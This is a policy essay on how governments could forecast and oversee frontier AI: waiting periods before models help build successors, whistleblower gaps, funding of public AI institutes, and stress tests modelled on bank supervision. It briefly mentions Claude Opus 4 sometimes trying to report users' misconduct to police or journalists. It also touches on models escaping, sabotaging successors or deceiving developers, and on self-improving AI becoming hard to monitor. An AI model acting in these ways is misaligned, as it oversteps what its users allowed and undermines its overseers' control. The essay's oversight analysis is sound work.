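Forecasts are harder to fit under whistleblower protections. An employee might see an internal forecast that a model due in six months will probably be able to shut down a power grid. The company has broken no law by making the forecast, and a court might decide that a model that doesn't exist yet poses no specific danger. An Anthropic employee who compared the company's public and private risk reports in August 2026 could have told the attorney general that the public version understated the speed-up, but would have been protected only if they reasonably believed that the understatement broke the law or hid a catastrophic danger. SB 53 does not count research automation as such a danger.

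Anthropic's stock-market listing in November gave its staff another form of whistleblower protection. US federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, so it could cover someone who revealed a forecast that contradicted what the company had told investors. EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but an alarming forecast isn't in itself a breach.

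Public warnings tend to avoid such details. CNBC reported that researchers left Anthropic around the time of Amodei's September essay and spoke publicly about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* mentions researchers' warnings that self-improving AI could become hard to monitor and control. An official could learn from these accounts that people with inside knowledge were frightened, but not how fast Anthropic's models were improving or when they might cross a threshold. Officials had to wait until METR's November report for an estimate of the speed.

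Employees who talk to evaluators may also be taking a risk. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Mowshowitz reports that all three had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face breach. According to Balesni, former colleagues were afraid the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

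Even if Balesni and Korbak are right, SB 53 might not have protected them, because the law doesn't protect disclosures to nonprofit evaluators. A company can therefore invite evaluators in and still punish an employee for telling them too much. California could fix this by extending the protection to disclosures made to registered evaluators.

### Ninety days before a model helps build its successor

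Amodei's second essay also proposed requiring a company with a significantly more capable frontier model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Meanwhile, the company could still test the model, use it for other work or sell it.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version. It also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It says the delay helped it fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

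Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, likes the waiting period but would also require a company to give the public access to a model for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, expects that companies would otherwise stop releasing anything close to their best models. Preparing a public release takes safeguards, legal work and training for tasks such as slide design, all of which slow down research. Releasing models that replace more and more workers could also provoke the government, while using them only inside the company would not.

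Suppose a company finishes a model on day 0, lets its staff use it immediately, and plans to release it on day 120. The last column shows what might happen if the company released the model sooner because of Patel's rule.

| | No rule | Amodei, 90 days | Patel, same release date | Patel, earlier release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff start using it for other work | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 |
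| The public can use it | Day 120 | Day 120 | Day 120 | Day 45 |
| It may help build its successor | Day 0 | Day 90 | Day 210 | Day 135 |
| Release lag | 120 days | 120 days | 120 days | 45 days |
| Research use before the public has it | 120 days | 30 days | None | None |

Amodei's rule leaves the release lag unchanged, so by itself it gives the public no new information. It would give evaluators and officials three months to examine the model before it could speed up research, but only if they knew the model existed. Patel's rule discourages secrecy, because every day a company delays releasing the model also delays its use in research. Under Patel's rule, a company could never use an unreleased model for research, whereas Amodei's rule would allow it from day 90.

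If a 90-day wait had begun when Anthropic gave its staff access to Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, the company could not have used the model to improve later ones until 25 May, seven weeks after announcing it. American and British testers would have had time to examine the model, but the European Commission would still have been waiting for access.

### Misuse, competition and enforcement

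Patel would let companies add safeguards before release, to address the objection that his rule would push them to release models that could help someone make a biological weapon. For example, Anthropic sells Claude Fable with strong safeguards and restricts Mythos to approved users, and he would count Fable's release as enough to permit research with Mythos. He also argues that if a company can't control a model well enough to release it to the public, it shouldn't trust that model to build a more powerful one.

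That argument is convincing for a model that might escape or sabotage its successor, but weaker for misuse. A perfectly obedient model could be safe when a company's own engineers use it and dangerous when a terrorist gets around its safeguards. Patel's rule would also encourage companies to rush their safeguards, since each week spent improving them would delay the company's research by a week.

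His rule might hide how much a model could speed up AI research, which is what governments most need to measure. He suggests that public models could refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign developers can't use them to catch up while American companies wait. Outsiders would then see how well a model codes or writes, but only evaluators with the unrestricted version could measure its effect on research.

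A company that waits alone loses ground to competitors that don't. Rodriguez notes that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A federal law would solve this problem among American companies but wouldn't bind Chinese ones. Lifland thinks making AI safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an international agreement.

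The wait may also slow research less than its length suggests, because researchers would keep working with the previous model. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a 60-day-old model can handle tasks about two-thirds as long as the newest model can, and a 14-day-old model can handle tasks more than nine-tenths as long. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they aren't independent. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

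Lifland generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a company that updates its model every day might never make one significantly better than the previous day's. Patel's rule would need to define public release, because otherwise a company could satisfy it by offering the model at a price that almost nobody would pay.

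Someone would also have to check which model was doing the research. Engineers who are allowed to use a new model for testing could easily ask it for ideas about the next one. An agency that received a summary every three months would be unlikely to find out. Embedded evaluators who could read the company's code and computing records would have a much better chance, and Amodei cites this kind of checking as a main reason for having them.

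## Building forecasting capacity in public institutions

A developer's report is useful to a government only if officials can check it, combine it with other companies' reports, and get somebody to act on it. Britain has built an institute that can do quite a lot of this checking. The United States also has good testers, but the White House has mostly made its decisions without them.

### Checking, combining and acting

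Checking a company's claims about a model takes computing power. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute warned that lower-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An agency that can afford only such tests will therefore tend to overestimate how safe models are.

A government also has to combine forecasts from several companies. Suppose three developers report a 40%, a 30% and a 20% chance of having, within a year, a model that can shut down a power grid. Officials want to know the chance that at least one will. If the chances are independent, the answer is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 66%. If all three companies are waiting for the same technical advance, and the weaker ones succeed only when the strongest does, the answer is 40%. No company can work out which figure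 is closer, because it doesn't know what its rivals assumed in their forecasts.

Tests of the best models also help to predict which abilities will soon be widely available. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, points out that once a frontier model has an ability, cheaper and freely downloadable models reliably follow. The British institute found a lag of four to seven months, so a hacking ability in a model released in January should be available to anyone between May and August. A hospital could plan its software repairs around those dates.

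Forecasters in public institutions can influence decisions only if somebody with power listens to them. In mid-2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that its tests had little influence. The decision to block the models came out of a struggle among presidential aides, cabinet members and business leaders. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

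### What the institutes have to work with

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million a year (about $88 million), with another £120 million promised in October 2026 | $10 million a year, plus $10 million spread over two years | €46.5 million to start with |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations | Under a third of the British total | 145, of whom 38 work on AI safety |
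| Power over developers | None | None | Can demand documents, test models and impose fines |

The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. CAISI and the AI Office do not appear to publish comparable figures.

Egan and colleagues cite expected AI investment of up to $320 billion by Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft in 2025. At that rate, the four companies spend CAISI's annual $10 million in about 16 minutes and the British institute's budget in under two and a half hours. This comparison exaggerates the agencies' disadvantage, because much of the companies' money goes on data centres and an agency doesn't have to train the models it tests. METR is a fairer comparison, and its $71 million in recent commitments is about seven times what Congress gives CAISI in a year.

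Almost everyone involved wants CAISI to have more funding. Egan and colleagues propose $59.2 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House bill would give CAISI $20 million and establish it permanently in law, though the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed at a hearing that CAISI could use more money. He said it was hard to recruit experts who could earn far more in industry, and hoped to attract them for temporary "tours of duty".

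The EU's AI Office has strong legal powers but has trouble hiring. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that only 34 people work on regulation and compliance, in addition to 38 on AI safety. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that at least two of the office's staff left in 2025 for the British institute, which is less bound by ordinary civil service procedures.

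The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 posts for 2027 and asked for experts in forecasting, horizon scanning and scenario analysis, among others. So the office wants to make its own forecasts, but the posts start as one-year contracts, depend on the 2027 budget, and are open only to EU citizens, which rules out most people who have worked at an American developer. The Commission published the advertisement in July, and the first new forecaster will arrive in January. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds, the length of task that models can complete will triple between those dates.

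### Oil figures that nobody trusted

The United States had a similar problem with oil. Before the 1973 embargo, the federal government took many of its energy figures from the industry. Its estimates of oil and gas reserves, for example, came from trade associations, the American Petroleum Institute and the American Gas Association. When petrol ran short and oil companies' profits rose, many Americans suspected the companies of holding back supplies, and officials could not show whether they were.

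In 1974 Congress let a new energy agency demand reports from anyone in the energy business, issue subpoenas, and send inspectors to measure fuel stocks and copy a company's books. In 1977 Congress created the Energy Information Administration (EIA), with similar powers, inside the new Department of Energy. The same law required the largest energy companies to file their accounts in a standard form, so that officials could compare profits from drilling or refining across companies. It also lets the head of the EIA publish statistical reports and forecasts without any other official's approval.

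The Energy Information Administration (EIA) began its own survey of reserves with the figures for 1977, and the trade associations soon stopped publishing theirs. The American Petroleum Institute still issues weekly figures on oil stocks, but its survey is voluntary, while companies are required to answer the EIA's.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has not been an especially good forecaster, even with better data. It badly underestimated how fast shale gas and solar power would grow. But it publishes comparisons of its old forecasts with what happened, so anyone can see how wrong it was and in which direction. People who disagree about energy policy can also at least start from the same figures.

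An AI counterpart to the US Energy Information Administration could start with things that are easy to count, such as computing power, chips, spending, and the dates when company staff first used each model. Capabilities are harder to measure because, unlike oil, they have no standard unit. Companies' capability indexes use different scales, so the agency would have to run its own common tests.

### How a bank stress test works

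Bank supervisors go further than the EIA by using companies' data to work out what would happen in a crisis. The first big American stress test came in 2009, when investors no longer believed what banks said about their losses. Supervisors examined the 19 largest banks, published a result for each, and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total.

The Federal Reserve now runs a test every year. It first writes a scenario and gives every bank the same one. In 2025, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third. The banks supply detailed data on their loans and investments in a standard format. The Federal Reserve then puts the data through its own models, most of which estimate losses on loans as:

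loss = share of loans that default × share of the money lost on each default × amount lent

If a bank has lent $200 billion in mortgages, 5% of them default in the scenario, and the bank loses 40% of the money it lent on those that default, it loses $4 billion. The Federal Reserve adds up the losses, estimates how much capital the bank would have left, and publishes the results. A bank that does badly has to hold more capital.

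### A stress test for AI developers

A public body could do much the same with frontier developers, perhaps every six months.

1. **It writes a common scenario.** For example, AI makes research progress 50% faster than today, and after six months criminals steal each company's best internal model and remove its safeguards.
2. **Each developer submits standard data.** This would include its internal models' results on common tests, the dates staff got access, the computing power planned for the next year, and the company's own forecast. The company would also lend the public body its best model for long enough to repeat some of the tests.
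3. **The public body makes its own estimate.** Suppose a company's best model can complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and officials think 160 hours would be dangerous. That is two doublings away. At 3.6 months each, the company gets there in 7.2 months, after the theft. If progress is 50% faster, each doubling takes 2.4 months and the company gets there in 4.8, so the thieves would get a dangerous model.
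4. **It publishes the scenario, the method and a result for the industry.** It might announce that two of five developers would have lost a dangerous model. Each company would see its own result, and officials responsible for power grids and banks would get the dates.

The public body could disagree with a company at the third step. If the company had assumed a doubling time of five months, it would have expected the danger in ten months and might have planned its security upgrade for month nine. Officials could ask why it expected progress to be slower than the recent trend, and require it to be ready for the faster case, without having to prove its forecast wrong.

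### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

The biggest difference is that there is no accepted model of AI risk. Banks have records of millions of loans through several recessions, so a supervisor can estimate how many borrowers default when unemployment reaches 10%. There is no such record of how often criminals with a 160-hour hacking model succeed in shutting down a power grid. The 160-hour limit in the test above is a guess, and the test forecasts only an ability. Whether that ability leads to harm depends on attackers, defenders and luck.

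Regulators' models can be badly wrong even with good data. The American regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies, ran a legally required stress test but never updated its model's estimates of how borrowers behave. Both companies kept passing until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008. A model of AI progress built on the trends of 2024 would have gone out of date much faster, since METR's estimate of how long it takes for the length of tasks AI can complete to double has roughly halved. The public body should therefore run several models and publish the range of answers, which would be wide.

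It is also unclear what an AI developer should have to do after a bad result. A supervisor can ask a bank to hold more capital and can adjust the amount. Capital protects against almost any kind of loss, whereas stronger security at an AI developer would help against theft but would not stop a model from deceiving the developer.

An AI developer largely creates the progress in its own scenario, whereas a bank in a stress test doesn't create the recession. The developer could get around a limit by splitting a planned training run in two or calling it something else. Bank supervisors also worry about gaming, and the Federal Reserve kept the details of its stress-test models secret for years partly for this reason. Banking groups sued in December 2024, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing those details. An AI agency could publish its forecasting method more safely than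 its test questions.

Even a crude test would make every company answer the same question at the same time, which no current reporting law requires. But I would treat its first few results as practice.

### Proposals for the United States

Egan and colleagues want the federal government to notice new AI capabilities early, change its policies quickly, and respond well when something goes wrong. They propose that it fund CAISI and that officials write contingency plans, report regularly to Congress, and review each serious incident. They expect voluntary sharing by companies to get harder, because a company that discloses problems can look worse than competitors that don't. For example, Anthropic drew criticism for disclosing that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to the police or journalists, and later tests found that other companies' models did the same. One developer's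 lawyers reportedly advised it not to help the government test for chemical and biological dangers, because doing so might create legal liability.

Even so, they ask officials only to prepare a plan for compulsory sharing in case voluntary sharing fails. That was a reasonable compromise in 2025. Since then CAISI has lost influence inside the government, and more information from companies would not fix that.

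Winter and Bullock argue more broadly in *Radical Optionality* that governments should prepare to regulate before deciding whether to. Governments would build expertise, acquire powers to gather information, protect whistleblowers and write definitions that officials can update quickly, while putting almost no restrictions on companies. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. If a prepared agency costs $100 million a year for five years and would save $20 billion in one large cyberattack, its expected savings exceed its cost if the chance of such an attack is above 2.5%.

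That calculation is persuasive only if the agency would save the $20 billion. The dispute over Mythos and Fable suggests that a government can have capable testers and still ignore them. People who distrust regulators will also suspect that an agency would use any new powers it was given.

Joint exercises are a cheap way to find out whether officials would take a forecast seriously. Egan and colleagues recommend that government, companies and nonprofits hold them regularly. Unlike RAND's games, a joint exercise could bring together CAISI's actual testers and the officials who would make the decisions, and use a real company's forecast as the evidence.

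Secondments, in which company researchers work for the government for a year or two, would bring in knowledge that officials can't get from reports. But that knowledge quickly goes out of date. If the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling at the current rate, the best model a researcher knew when they left a developer a year ago could handle tasks only about a tenth as long as today's best model can. Secondees would need replacing often, and each replacement would mean another person moving between a developer and the agency that checks it.

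### A forecasting panel with private data

The public forecasting panels described earlier work from public information. A government could also give a panel confidential data to test how much it improves forecasts. Suppose it recruits 20 good forecasters with security clearance. Ten see only public information, and the other ten also see companies' internal test scores and planned training runs. All 20 answer the same questions about the coming year, and the government later compares their accuracy. If the second group does much better, the case for compulsory reporting gets stronger. If it doesn't, officials could shift some of their attention from companies' private information to questions that nobody, including the companies, can answer.

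Telling a small advantage from luck would take many questions over several years. Publishing the answers could also reveal secrets. If the informed group's estimate jumped from 20% to 70% in a month, rivals and investors would guess that some company had made a breakthrough. The government could reduce this risk by asking about the industry as a whole and publishing on fixed dates. It would also have to ban panel members from trading AI companies' shares.

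Britain already does something similar for public finances. Its Office for Budget Responsibility uses confidential government data to make independent forecasts, publishes them, and reports on its past errors. In November 2025 it accidentally put its forecasts online shortly before the chancellor's budget speech, and its chairman resigned.

### Countries without developers of their own

Most governments could not afford even a team like CAISI's alone, but they could fund one together. If 22 countries each paid £3 million a year, they would match the British institute's regular budget. A developer would also find a joint institute easier to deal with than 22 separate ones, and its members could bargain together for early access. That might have helped in the spring of 2026, when Britain could test Mythos but the EU could not.

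Ten members, including Kenya, Singapore and the EU, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, and the network has run joint tests of how models behave in different languages. The tests are useful to countries that Silicon Valley companies rarely test for, but taking part does not give a member access to an unreleased model.

Finnish President Alexander Stubb launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September with Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre. They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to agree on common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help with verification, and bring states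 together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counted 22 leaders among the first supporters of the call, which is not binding. That first list did not include the United States and China, which have the leading developers, or Britain, which has the best-funded testers. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep seeking an agreement despite American resistance, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

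Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Before 1991, the agency's inspectors in Iraq mostly visited sites the government had declared, and they missed a secret weapons programme. The agency later gained wider rights of access in countries that agreed to them. An AI inspectorate that tested only the models companies told it about would likewise miss undisclosed internal models, and it would have no physical material like uranium to look for.

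The UN has less demanding work under way. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on the same day as the Finnish and Norwegian call, and Secretary-General António Guterres invited experts from developers and safety institutes to contribute, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The panel can give a small country a better summary of the evidence than the country could write itself, but the panel depends on what developers choose to share.

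Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, thinks a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States could already enforce existing laws, including those against hacking. He is probably right that enforcement should come first, but it would still leave Kenya dependent on what the EU and the United States decided to tell it.

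### Leaks and political pressure

A public body that holds developers' plans could attract spies, and it could also leak the plans by accident, as Britain's budget forecasters did with their own figures. It could limit the damage from either by leaving the most sensitive data on the companies' premises and storing only its conclusions. The law could also protect the data. In America, the Energy Information Administration has been able since 2002 to collect some data under a promise to use it only for statistics, and an official who discloses that data can go to prison for up to five years.

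Companies speak more freely to a body that can't punish them. American pilots, for instance, report their mistakes to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator. A government could likewise separate its AI forecasters from its enforcers. It might still have to act on what the forecasters learned, so company data could pass between the two, but only when there was an immediate danger.

CAISI has already faced political interference. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed the agency's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. By November the administration had renamed the agency the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the agency had no permanent head. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety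 are reporting* (2026) says that officials there had to start reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften the agency's findings to please the industry, while others think the closer connection could bring the agency more attention and money.

Both could be true. The British institute is also close to power, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister, and this seems to have helped it. The important difference is that it still publishes. Congress could give CAISI the same right the EIA has to publish without approval. That would make interference more visible but not impossible, because a president can still dismiss people, as Trump did when he fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report.

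### Dependence on company staff

An institute that hires experts from AI companies may also come to see things as the companies do. Leung used to work at OpenAI, as did the British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano. Neither institute could do its job without such people. Their record so far is mostly reassuring, since the British institute has found and published weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

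Gifts from AI companies may be a bigger risk than old friendships. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is three times the AI Security Institute's regular annual budget. The lab is separate from the institute and does not regulate either company, but a government that relies on their gifts for its biological defences may hesitate to confront them. It could avoid this by paying for the models itself.

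Staff may also own shares in the companies they assess. A researcher who joins a public institute from Anthropic could hold stock worth many times a government salary, and a bad test result might lower the stock's price. Governments could require new staff to sell their shares or bar them from decisions about their former employer. Either rule would make hiring harder, and in an institute with only a few dozen technical staff, the second might exclude the person who understands the model best.
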